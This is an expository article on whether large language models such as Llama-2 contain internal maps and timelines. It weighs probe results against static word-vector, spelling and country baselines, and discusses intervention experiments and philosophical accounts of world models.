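| *New York Times* headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

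The places worldwide come from English Wikipedia and had at least 5,000 page views over three years. About a quarter of their names originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to names like "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the activation at the state's name. The changed names still include the state, which probably helps explain why spelling does so well.

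Garg suggests reporting how much of the gap between spelling and a perfect score the model closes, (R² − floor) / (1 − floor), where the floor is the R² from spelling. Llama-2-70B closes 77% of the gap for places worldwide, 58% for historical figures and 54% for headlines. It closes 4% for places in New York City, where its score is within the margin of error of the floor. The floor for songs, films and books may be low partly because Gurnee and Tegmark kept all of a creator's works on the same side of the data split, so a probe could not learn a singer's name from one song and use it to date another.

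In all six data sets, R² rose through the first half of Llama-2's layers and then levelled off. Probes with a small neural network did barely better than linear ones, so the information is close to linear. Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on only the leading principal components of the activations. A few components were enough to put the predictions in roughly the right order, but a high R² required many more.

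A distance correlation depends mostly on the directions with the largest spread. Some of the information about location is in directions strong enough to noticeably affect the distances. However, the first few components mainly separated different types of item, so they would put a lake far from a town on its shore.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw their results as evidence that language models learn coherent representations of the world and not just superficial statistics. They added that a static map is not yet a causal model of the world.

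### Leaving out a country

Gurnee and Tegmark worried that a probe could score well even if Llama-2 had only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. To test this, they fitted the probe without any places from one country, then used it to predict the locations of that country's places. A probe that relied on separate country features would have no information about where the missing country was.

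They measured the result by proximity error. For each place, this is the share of all places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own prediction is. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The measure allows for the fact that an error of 500 km matters more on the crowded US East Coast than in Siberia. For Llama-2-70B, the averages were:

| What they left out | Error when included in training | Error when left out |
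|---|---|---|
| A country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| A US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| A New York City borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| A century (historical figures) | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| A decade (songs, films and books) | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| A year (headlines) | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for countries more than doubled but stayed well below chance. The probe tended to put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself represents location, but conceded that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could produce the same result.

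A rough calculation suggests that continent features would be enough to produce an error as low as the one Gurnee and Tegmark found. If the probe puts every place in the missing country at the centre of its continent, the places with predictions closer to the true location will mostly be on the same continent. The Americas have the largest share of the places, about 31%. Even if half of them had closer predictions, the proximity error would be only about 0.15, below the 0.164 that Gurnee and Tegmark found. The test is therefore evidence against separate country features, but not against a combination of country and continent features.

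Leaving a century out of the training data made almost no difference. But most of the omitted centuries had neighbours on both sides in that data, so the probe only had to interpolate, and vocabulary that changes gradually over time would be enough to do so.

### Word vectors on the same names

Barenholtz ran the missing comparison on two of the data sets, with the same kind of probe and the same split between training and test items. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors:

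| | Places worldwide | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Word vectors therefore account for about half the variance, and Llama-2 does much better. (The announcement of the paper, MPCR Lab's *New Paper*, gives a higher range of 0.71 to 0.87 for word vectors. That range comes from an earlier version, which included an analysis of 272 cities that the latest version leaves out.)

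Garg's spelling baseline beats all three sets of word vectors, with 0.61 for places and 0.60 for years of death. The comparison isn't exact, because Barenholtz left out places whose names contained no word in the vocabulary (up to 15% of them), and Garg also tried nonlinear predictors. But it suggests that averaged word vectors are a weak baseline for these names. Places or people that share a name also get the same averaged vector.

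To find out how much this ambiguity matters, Barenholtz turned to Wikipedia2Vec, a set of vectors trained on English Wikipedia. It gives each article its own vector, learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. Paris in France and Paris in Texas therefore have different vectors. These entity vectors are as static as ordinary word vectors, since no network processes the name. They exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures, and the next table covers only those items:

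| | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

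For years of death, the difference in R² between the entity vectors and Llama-2-7B is too small to distinguish from zero. For places, Llama-2-7B's R² is 0.11 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.24.

The median errors show a larger gap than R² does. The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B in R² for coordinates, but their median error is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama-2-7B's. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very bad predictions can lower it as much as many mediocre ones. Pythia probably locates most places fairly well and a minority very badly, while the entity vectors are moderately wrong about most places. The median error is therefore more informative about which representation is more like a map.

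The entity vectors have an advantage over Llama-2 because each one already represents a specific place or person, whereas Llama-2 has to work out from the name which one is meant. They also benefit from having been trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place data. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that fixed associations can reach these scores, rather than as a fair comparison with Llama-2.

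Llama-2 has advantages too, including far more training text and 4,096 numbers per item instead of 300. The extra numbers matter little, since reducing them to 300 principal components lowered R² for places only from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude.

The results also may not extend to other items or to larger models. Items without an entity vector are harder for every representation. For example, Llama-2-7B's R² for latitude is 0.89 on places with an entity vector and 0.70 on places without one. Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-70B has an R² of 0.84 for years of death on the full data set, compared with 0.79 for the 7B model, so it might beat the entity vectors on dates as well.

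### How much of the score comes from knowing the country

A probe can get a high R² without locating anything within a country. Barenholtz measured this with a group-membership oracle, a predictor that receives only the true country of each test place and outputs the average coordinates of that country's places in the training data. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2-7B's 0.88. For historical figures, the oracle receives the century of death, and its R² rounds to 1.00 because its typical error is only about 29 years, while the years of death have a standard deviation of over 400 years.

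Llama-2's errors are mostly about which country a place is in. Barenholtz replaced each of the probe's predictions with the average prediction for all places in the true country. This discards all the probe's information about positions within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

To measure order within countries directly, he subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left. The oracle scores 0 on this test. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude, 0.23 for longitude, and 0.12 for years within centuries.

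These correlations look low, but a real map with large errors would also have trouble ordering places within a country. Suppose a map is blurred by the same amount everywhere, with independent errors for each place. If *w* is the share of the variance that lies within groups, the expected correlation within groups is

*r* = √( *w* / (*w* + 1 − *R*²) )

For latitude, *w* is 0.04, and Llama-2's R² is 0.88, so *r* is √(0.04/0.16), or 0.50. The table compares the correlations that Barenholtz measured with the ones this formula predicts, shown in brackets:

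| | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries | Year within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 (0.26) | 0.05 (0.24) | 0.05 (0.09) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 (0.38) | 0.12 (0.35) | 0.10 (0.11) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 (0.50) | 0.23 (0.45) | 0.12 (0.13) |

For dates, both language models order people within centuries about as well as a timeline with similar random error at every date would. Their low correlations within centuries therefore follow from the size of their overall errors and are no extra evidence against a timeline.

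For places, every representation has lower correlations than an evenly blurred map, so the representations seem to identify a place's country better than its location within that country. A minority of badly misplaced names could also lower these correlations. Llama-2 comes closest to the blurred map and GloVe is furthest from it, so Llama-2's advantage does not come only from identifying the right country more often.

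### What remains after removing the country

In the earlier test, Barenholtz removed country membership from Llama-2's activations. The correlations within countries then rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, presumably because the original probe was fitted mainly to tell countries apart. The activations therefore contain more information about positions within countries than the original probe recovered.

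To check whether word vectors contain the same information, Barenholtz then removed the part of the remaining activations that word vectors could predict, and the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing random directions with the same total variance instead left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Word vectors therefore account for some, but not most, of the order within countries.

For dates, the same step lowered the correlation within centuries from 0.13 to 0.03, so word vectors account for nearly all of this weak correlation. Barenholtz did not repeat the step with entity vectors, which might have accounted for more.

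### Leaving out a continent or a period

If a probe for country features can fall back on continents, a stricter test is to leave out a whole continent. Barenholtz did this for Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania in turn, and pooled the predictions. For historical figures, he left out each of five periods with about equal numbers of people:

| | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
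| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2vec | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | −0.03 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |

A negative R² means that guessing the average would have been better. Every representation failed on the continents. When the Americas were left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, nearly halfway around the world.

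Even a real map could fail this test, because a linear probe has to extrapolate far beyond the coordinates in its training data. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, a probe constructs latitude and longitude by combining waves. A combination that looks like a straight line across Europe, Africa and Asia need not stay straight across the Atlantic. The failure shows that these probes have not found a coordinate system that extends to unseen continents, but the activations could still contain a map.

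The results for periods are more favourable to the language models. With random splits, the entity vectors were about as accurate as Llama-2-7B on years of death. When whole periods were left out, Llama-2 and Pythia did better than guessing the average, while all the static vectors did worse than guessing it. The language models' scores are low, but they suggest that the models' activations change more consistently from one period to the next than the static vectors do.

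Extrapolation is part of the difficulty here too. Llama-2's median error was between 97 and 133 years for the three middle periods, but 509 years for people who died before 1151 and 337 years for those who died after 1814.

### Country features in a distance correlation

The objection about country features is much less serious for a distance correlation than for a probe, because these features place all countries equally far apart. They can affect the correlation only by making places in the same country closer together than places in different countries.

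That contrast is worth little when there are many countries. Take 100 countries with two cities each. The 200 cities form 19,900 pairs, and only 100 of those pairs are within a country. Suppose cities in different countries are 8,000 km apart on average, cities in the same country are 300 km apart, and the distances over all pairs have a standard deviation of 4,500 km. If *p* is the share of pairs within a country, the distance correlation of a pure country code is

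*r* = (8,000 − 300) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) / 4,500

Here *p* is 100/19,900, or 0.005, so its square root is 0.071 and *r* is 0.12. A probe could get a nearly perfect R² from the same code if it were trained on enough places from each country.

The correlation of 0.12 would still pass a permutation test. Its standard deviation under shuffling is at most 0.007 by the variance formula for shuffled labels, so the correlation is about 17 standard deviations above zero.

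The baseline depends heavily on the list of places. With many cities in each of the 100 countries, *p* approaches 0.01 and the correlation rises to 0.17. With ten countries and the same distances, the correlation approaches 0.5. For the ten cities in Croatia and Serbia, it was 0.67. Anyone who reports a distance correlation can compute this baseline from the list by setting the distance between two places to 0 if they are in the same country and 1 if they are not.

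Coarser groups are a bigger problem. Suppose the 100 countries are divided equally among five continents, and the network also has a yes-or-no feature for each continent. Cities in different countries on the same continent then differ in two features, and cities on different continents differ in four, so their Euclidean distances are √2 and 2. If cities in different countries on the same continent are 3,000 km apart on average and the other figures stay the same, the correlation rises from 0.12 to 0.53, even though the features don't encode where the continents are or where the countries are within them.

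A distance correlation of 0.3 on a long list of cities from many countries could therefore rule out representations that encode only a city's country, but not ones that encode both its country and its continent. Languages or climates shared between countries could raise the correlation in the same way as continents.

With only one item per country, a pure country code makes all the distances equal, so it can't produce a correlation. The average rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.21 that Chen and colleagues found for countries in GPT-Neo, an open model, must therefore come from chance or from something that some countries share, such as a region, a language or a position on a map.

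Liétard and colleagues compared the average cosine similarity between cities in the same country with the average between cities in different countries. The two averages were 0.51 and 0.24 for word2vec, 0.77 and 0.65 for BERT-large, and 0.90 and 0.89 for GPT-2. Every model groups cities by country to some extent. But nearly all pairs in a worldwide list are in different countries, and these averages don't show whether the models place France closer to Belgium than to Japan.

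### Newer models

Barenholtz recommends running the static baseline on larger models. Other studies from 2026 have looked for similar geographic information in newer models, but without that baseline.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, trained probes on 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They used 45 world cities, each in the phrase "The city of [name]". R² was between 0.43 and 0.68 in every model, and about zero when they shuffled the coordinates. These scores are lower than Llama-2's, probably because each probe was trained on only 36 cities.

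Scores did not rise clearly with model size. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, reached 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, and the largest, Qwen2.5-72B, reached 0.58 and 0.45. With 45 cities, differences this large could easily be noise.

Wu and colleagues found that only the world map appeared consistently in all 17 models. Several other reported parallels between language models and brains depended on how researchers measured them. They argue that a probe avoids the choices that distorted those other results, such as how strongly to alter a model's activations. But shuffling the coordinates only tests whether a score exceeds chance, and word vectors, spelling and country features would also score above chance.

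*GPSBench* (2026) asked 14 language models to match coordinates to places, testing their answers rather than their activations. GPT-5.1 got the country right 81% of the time, the province 61% and the city 13%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 96.5%, 73% and 23%. The drop from country to city resembles the results for Llama-2, but some drop is inevitable because naming a city takes much more precision than naming a country.

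In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (September 2026), Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues used commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and did not train a probe. For latitude, they paired places in the far north with places in the far south, subtracted the southern vector from the northern one in each pair, and added up the differences. A place's score is the cosine between its vector and this sum. The score resembles the "linguistic latitude" that Gatti and colleagues computed from compass words, except that places define the direction.

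With two pairs of places for each axis and one of Google's embedding models, the scores for famous places correlated at 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. These results are striking because the method can learn far less of the map from its training data than a probe can.

The value for longitude is less impressive than it looks, because most places lie in three broad bands. Suppose a third of them are spread around 90° west, a third around 10° east and a third around 100° east, with a standard deviation of 25 degrees in each band. Predicting the mean longitude of its band for every place would then give a correlation of 0.95 with the true longitudes.

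Other results suggest that the vectors reflect how people write about a place. The method put the Statue of Liberty far from New York. Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that this may be because the statue has many replicas around the world, or because *statue* and *liberty* are common words.

They used the same method to order texts by date. For State of the Union speeches by Republican presidents between 1988 and 2019, one model's scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.87 with the year. Four Republicans held office in that period, so a system that only recognised the speaker could put most pairs of speeches in the right order.

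On news articles from 2020 to 2025, the method ordered days well when they fell between the days that defined the axis, but it did not extrapolate reliably to earlier or later ones. Feuerstein and colleagues concluded that the axis reflects changes in what the news was about during that period, not time in general. In preliminary tests, the order remained after they masked years, events and people's names, but gradual changes in vocabulary would also produce this result.

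## Whether matching a text-statistics baseline counts against a world model

Averaged word vectors reach more than half of Llama-2-7B's probe score on places, and vectors for Wikipedia entities match its score on years of death. Critics can turn these results into an argument:

1. Static word vectors have no world model.
2. They reach a certain score.
3. The language model's score is no higher, or is higher only because the model does the same thing more precisely.
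4. So the score is no evidence that the language model has a world model.

This conclusion is weaker than the claim that the language model has no world model. If systems with and without a world model are equally likely to reach a score, that score is not evidence for or against a world model. Barenholtz draws only the weaker conclusion and states that his results do not show that language models lack world models.

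Premise 2 is a matter of measurement, so the dispute is about premises 1 and 3.

### Do static vectors have a world model?

Premise 1 may be false, though it sounds obvious because a set of static vectors is just a table of numbers. Geography is one of the causes of co-occurrence. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, a hidden coordinate such as position affects which words occur together, and the vectors recover it. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) describes learning a world model as a "non-trivial recovery" of the hidden variables that generated the data. Static vectors might fit this description, depending on what "non-trivial" excludes.

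The recovery can be very indirect. Barenholtz looked for the words whose GloVe vectors are most similar to those of eastern or western place names. Eastern names were closer to British spellings such as *learnt* and *organising*, and western names were closer to words such as *ucla* and *purdue*. Spelling conventions follow the history of the British Empire, so a probe that relies on them gets longitude right partly by accident.

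Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose a precise definition. A network contains a world model if a simple function, usually a linear one, turns its activations into a simplified description of the world. Static vectors roughly meet this condition. To exclude trivial cases, the paper adds three more:

- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function gets the same description from the network's input.
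- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function gets it from the output.
- It is *causal* if the description determines some aspect of the output, so that changing it changes the output to match.

Li and colleagues point out that co-occurrence data already contain a rough linear model of geography. They conclude that it would take more work to show that Llama-2's map is learned in their sense.

Whether matching a text-statistics baseline counts against a world model depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the tokens of a name, which are all Llama-2 receives, then Llama-2 learned a good part of its map, because its activations predict locations worldwide much better than spelling does. If the input is the statistics of the whole training text, only what the activations capture beyond the static vectors counts as learned.

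People use "world model" in at least three senses, and static vectors satisfy them to different degrees:

| Sense | What it requires | Do static vectors satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| A literal map | A simple function recovers positions from the vectors | Yes, roughly |
| A structure the system uses | Changing the positions changes the output to match | Only for predicting nearby words |
| A causal model that supports prediction | The system can work out answers to new questions | No |

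The second row needs some explanation. Word2vec uses the dot products of word vectors to predict which words occur together, so moving the vector for Paris towards the one for Tokyo would change the words it predicts near *Paris*. But it never uses the vectors to work out a distance or a route.

### Marcus's reply and structural representation

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Gurnee and Tegmark in *muddles about models* (2023) with the third sense in mind. He had little doubt about their results but objected that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". He noted that researchers had already extracted rough maps from text with older techniques, which work because text often mentions Dallas and Austin in sentences about Texas. In his view, a model has to be useful for other purposes, such as navigation. He also pointed out that Gurnee and Tegmark's map puts dozens of cities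 in the Atlantic Ocean.

Ernest Davis, who wrote a book on AI with Marcus, suggested choosing a city that the probe puts in the Atlantic and asking the language model how far it is from a city that the probe puts in the right place. Davis argued that if the answer does not reflect the wrong position, the model is not using the map. He was confident that the answer would not reflect it.

A correct answer would be ambiguous, though. The probe may have decoded the wrong position from activations that represent the city's location correctly, or the distance may have appeared in the model's training text. It would be more informative if the model's errors about distances correlated with the probe's errors across many cities, because both would then probably depend on the same internal positions.

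Davis also objected that the map treats longitude as a number from −180 to 180 that doesn't wrap around. On that scale, Suva in Fiji and Apia in Samoa are about 350 degrees apart, although the real distance is less than 1,200 km. But this limitation comes from the probe, which Gurnee and Tegmark fitted to longitude as a plain number. A distance correlation avoids it by using great-circle distances.

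Philosophers have studied the second sense in detail. On structural accounts of representation, one thing represents another partly because relations among its parts match relations among the other's parts, as distances on a paper map match distances on the ground. Such matches are very common, so most of these accounts also require that the system use the match to succeed at some task.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies this requirement to language models and divides it into two parts. The model's processing must respond to the internal relations, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the world. Williams gives the example of a frog whose patterns of brain activity happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. That match would not help explain anything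 the frog does.

Williams warns that a match between a model's activations and geography could be a side effect if the model uses only a match with text statistics, which themselves match geography. But he thinks a model trained only on text could represent the real world, because a map could be a useful step towards predicting the next word.

If a world model is just a rough map, premise 1 is therefore false, and equal scores would suggest that both systems have one. If a world model has to support new inferences, premise 1 is true, but a probe score or distance correlation could not have established such a model anyway. The argument is most effective against an intermediate claim, that the activations contain more information than word associations supply. Gurnee and Tegmark made a similar claim when they contrasted coherent representations with superficial statistics.

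### When precision becomes a difference in kind

For places, Llama-2-7B clearly scores higher than all the static vectors, so premise 3 depends on whether it gets its higher score only in the same way they get theirs. Barenholtz argues that most of the advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Within continents, for example, Llama-2's predicted latitudes correlate with the true ones at 0.80, compared with 0.33 for GloVe, but a predictor given only each place's country reaches 0.92.

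With enough groups, however, sorting can locate a place as precisely as a map can. Suppose a network splits the globe into a western and an eastern half, then splits each part the same way, for ten steps in all, with one yes-or-no feature per step. Those ten features give the longitude to within 0.35 degrees, or 39 km at the equator. A linear probe can recover the longitude by giving each feature half the weight of the one before.

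The distances between these codes still match real distances poorly. Two towns a kilometre apart on either side of the Greenwich meridian have the codes 0111111111 and 1000000000, which differ in all ten features. Two places on opposite sides of the globe can differ in only one feature. For 1,024 places spaced evenly round the equator, the probe's R² is 1, but the number of differing features correlates at only 0.18 with real distance.

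Two representations can therefore differ in kind even when their errors are equally small. The difference shows in whether nearby places on opposite sides of a border have similar activations, and whether the distances between groups are right. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that Llama-2 uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a combination of the nearest ones. Such a mesh would give neighbouring places similar activations even across a border, which a list of separate groups cannot do.

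Barenholtz also measured how much of the location information in Llama-2's activations is also in static word vectors. He removed everything in the activations that a linear function could predict from the word vectors. R² for latitude and longitude dropped from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the set of vectors. Adding GloVe vectors to the full activations raised R² by at most 0.01, so the activations already contained nearly all the location information in the GloVe vectors.

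Matching a text-statistics baseline does not show that what the model shares with the baseline is mere association. Word vectors would predict much of even an excellent map of the world, so removing the part they predict would damage the map.

Each entity vector already stands for one particular place, while Llama-2 has to identify the place from its name. The comparison is still a fair test of whether associations can carry location, because working out which Paris someone means is a separate problem, but it is not a fair test of which system does better. Llama-2's handicap may be small, since Gurnee and Tegmark found that telling it that a place was in the US or New York City made little difference to its scores.

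A more serious concern is that the entity vectors also learn from links between articles. An article about a town often links to neighbouring towns, and the editors who add those links know where the towns are.

### Changing a city's position inside the network

Even a perfect match with the map would not show that a model uses it. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the activations and measured the effect on answers. They studied DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, two models with between one and two billion parameters. Their evidence from distances was weak. The average rank correlation was about 0.2, and only five of 20 countries had a significant correlation of their own. The interventions gave clearer results. The first worked as follows:

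1. Train a probe to predict a city's coordinates from the activations at a middle layer.
2. Train a classifier to predict the city's country from the last layer.
3. Change the middle-layer activation in small steps, so that the probe's prediction moves towards the true location or away from it.
4. Run the remaining layers and check whether the classifier's accuracy has changed.

For GPT-Neo, accuracy rose when the prediction moved towards the true location and fell when it moved away. Random noise had no effect. Chen and colleagues also moved the activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the answer.

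The later layers therefore respond to the directions that the probe found. But a model with only a separate feature for each country would respond the same way. Because a probe weights such features by their countries' coordinates, moving an activation west along the probe's direction strengthens the features of all western countries and weakens those of all eastern ones. This would raise Argentina and Brazil and lower Japan, China and South Korea, as in the experiment.

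It would also raise the United States almost as much as Argentina, because Tokyo and Buenos Aires differ much more in longitude than in latitude. Chen and colleagues do report increases on the left side of the world map and decreases on the right. A classifier that used real coordinates linearly could produce the same pattern, so the result fits both accounts.

The second experiment used GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt named a city and its district and continued "is located in the country of". Taking 80 steps towards the true location raised the share of correct answers by only 0.2 percentage points, while taking 80 steps away lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better location information could not help much.

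The procedure could also explain much of the difference. With a linear probe and squared error, each step changes the error in proportion to its current size. If each step changes the error by 5%, 80 steps towards the true location leave less than 2% of it, and the activation hardly moves after that. Eighty steps away multiply the error by about 50, so an error of 10 degrees becomes 500 degrees, which is outside the range of latitude and longitude. An activation that far from normal could ruin the answer regardless of what the direction encodes. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with equally large random changes for this experiment.

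Williams raises two further objections. First, GPT-Neo's training rewards only the prediction of text, so he would judge its answers by how probable they are in text, not by whether they are true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had written about it yet, *Warsaw* would be false but still the best prediction. Second, Chen and colleagues varied only the match with the real map. Williams proposes varying the match with text statistics separately, to find out which affects the predictions more. This requires cases where the two differ. For example, *Sydney* may occur with *Australia* more often than *Canberra* does.

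### Neurons, birth years and described scenes

Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on single neurons in Llama-2-7B whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe for location or date. In one experiment, they fixed the value of a "time neuron" while the model filled in the decade after "19" in a sentence saying when a famous work was written. Changing the value changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book.

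They also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten Wikipedia passages where each change hurt the model's predictions most. For one space neuron, all ten passages were about climate. In the worst case, the correct code for a tropical savanna climate became about eight times less likely. For the other, the correct next word was *Europe* in five of the ten passages. The model uses these neurons to predict text, but judging by the lists, the two space neurons look more like features for climate and for Europe than like coordinates on a map.

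In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) tested whether larger changes to a model's activations have larger effects. For 1,000 well-known people, they found the directions in Llama-2-13B's activations that best predicted the model's own answers for their birth years. They then moved the activations of other people along these directions.

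With its activations unchanged, the model correctly gave 1902 as Karl Popper's birth year. When the activations were changed along one of the six main directions, its answers ran from 1880 to 2012, and their rank correlation with the size of the change was 0.98. Along the weakest of the six, the correlation was 0.39. Answers that shift in order as the change grows are better evidence of a timeline than a change in a single answer. But a direction that runs from the vocabulary of earlier periods to that of later ones could produce a similar pattern.

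The same paper gives the example of Zittau, a German town. As the intervention grew stronger, the model's answer for the town's population went from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion. The last two figures are roughly the populations of China and the world. The intervention may therefore have led the model to produce familiar numbers instead of moving the town along a scale.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the positions of objects relative to one another, such as above or to the left. Changing the activations along the corresponding directions changed the answers as intended in 74.3% of cases. This test is useful because it doesn't rely on famous places, whose locations a model can associate with their names. But the researchers changed the activations at the final token, where the model predicts the next word, so they may have made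 a word like *right* more likely without changing where the model represents the object.

Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on directions between cities. It usually failed without the coordinates, so it is a clearer case of a network using its map, although it did not learn from text.

### Tests on which the two accounts disagree

A place's position in activation space should depend on the words that usually surround its name if activations reflect only word associations, and on where the place is if the model has a map. Barenholtz suggests testing places for which these predictions differ.

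Invented places are useful because the training text contains nothing about them. Suppose a prompt introduces a town called Ovrel with one of these sentences:

- Ovrel is 350 km north of Madrid.
- Madrid is 350 km north of Ovrel.

Both sentences contain the same words, so their averaged static vectors are identical. But the first puts Ovrel near Santander, on Spain's north coast, and the second near Granada, in the south. An investigator could write such descriptions for 50 invented towns, record the activation at a later mention of each name, and correlate the distances between activations with the distances between the described positions. The baseline would use the averaged word vectors of the descriptions.

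A correlation well above that baseline would rule out fixed associations as the whole explanation. But the model might still have combined *north* with *Madrid* without relating Ovrel to anywhere else. To test this, researchers can ask about cities that the description does not mention, for example whether Ovrel is closer to Bilbao or to Málaga.

A failure would be harder to interpret. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) illustrates this with networks trained on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The questions identified each city only by a code number. In a network trained on seven kinds of question, the main components of the activations formed a recognisable world map, although the network never received any coordinates.

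Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained this network further, mainly on one kind of question at a time. After training on angles, the network could use the new cities in other kinds of question too. After training on distances, it could use them only for distances. A network can therefore have a map and still fail to add new places to it. Describing a place in a prompt may avoid this problem because it involves no further training, but a language model could still fail to add the place to its map for similar reasons.

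Another test could use real places whose associations in text are misleading. Cayenne is the capital of French Guiana, an overseas part of France, so text about it probably mentions Paris and French ministries often. But the city is about 7,000 km from Paris and only about 330 km from Paramaribo, the capital of Suriname. A similar test for dates could use Hilary Mantel's novel *Wolf Hall*, which is about the court of Henry VIII but came out in 2009. A model that relied on the vocabulary of the period would date it far too early.

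An investigator should measure these associations instead of guessing them. One way is to collect sets of three places, A, B and C, in which A is closer to B on the map but closer to C in GloVe. The score is the share of sets in which the model's activations put A closer to B.

GloVe scores 0% on these sets because they were chosen from its failures. That score is not a fair baseline, since some of GloVe's errors are random. If GloVe and fastText each erred independently on 30% of all sets, fastText would get 70% of the sets GloVe fails on right. The investigator therefore needs to score other static vectors, including entity vectors, on the same sets. If a language model clearly beat all of them, its activations would have to encode something about position that those vectors miss.
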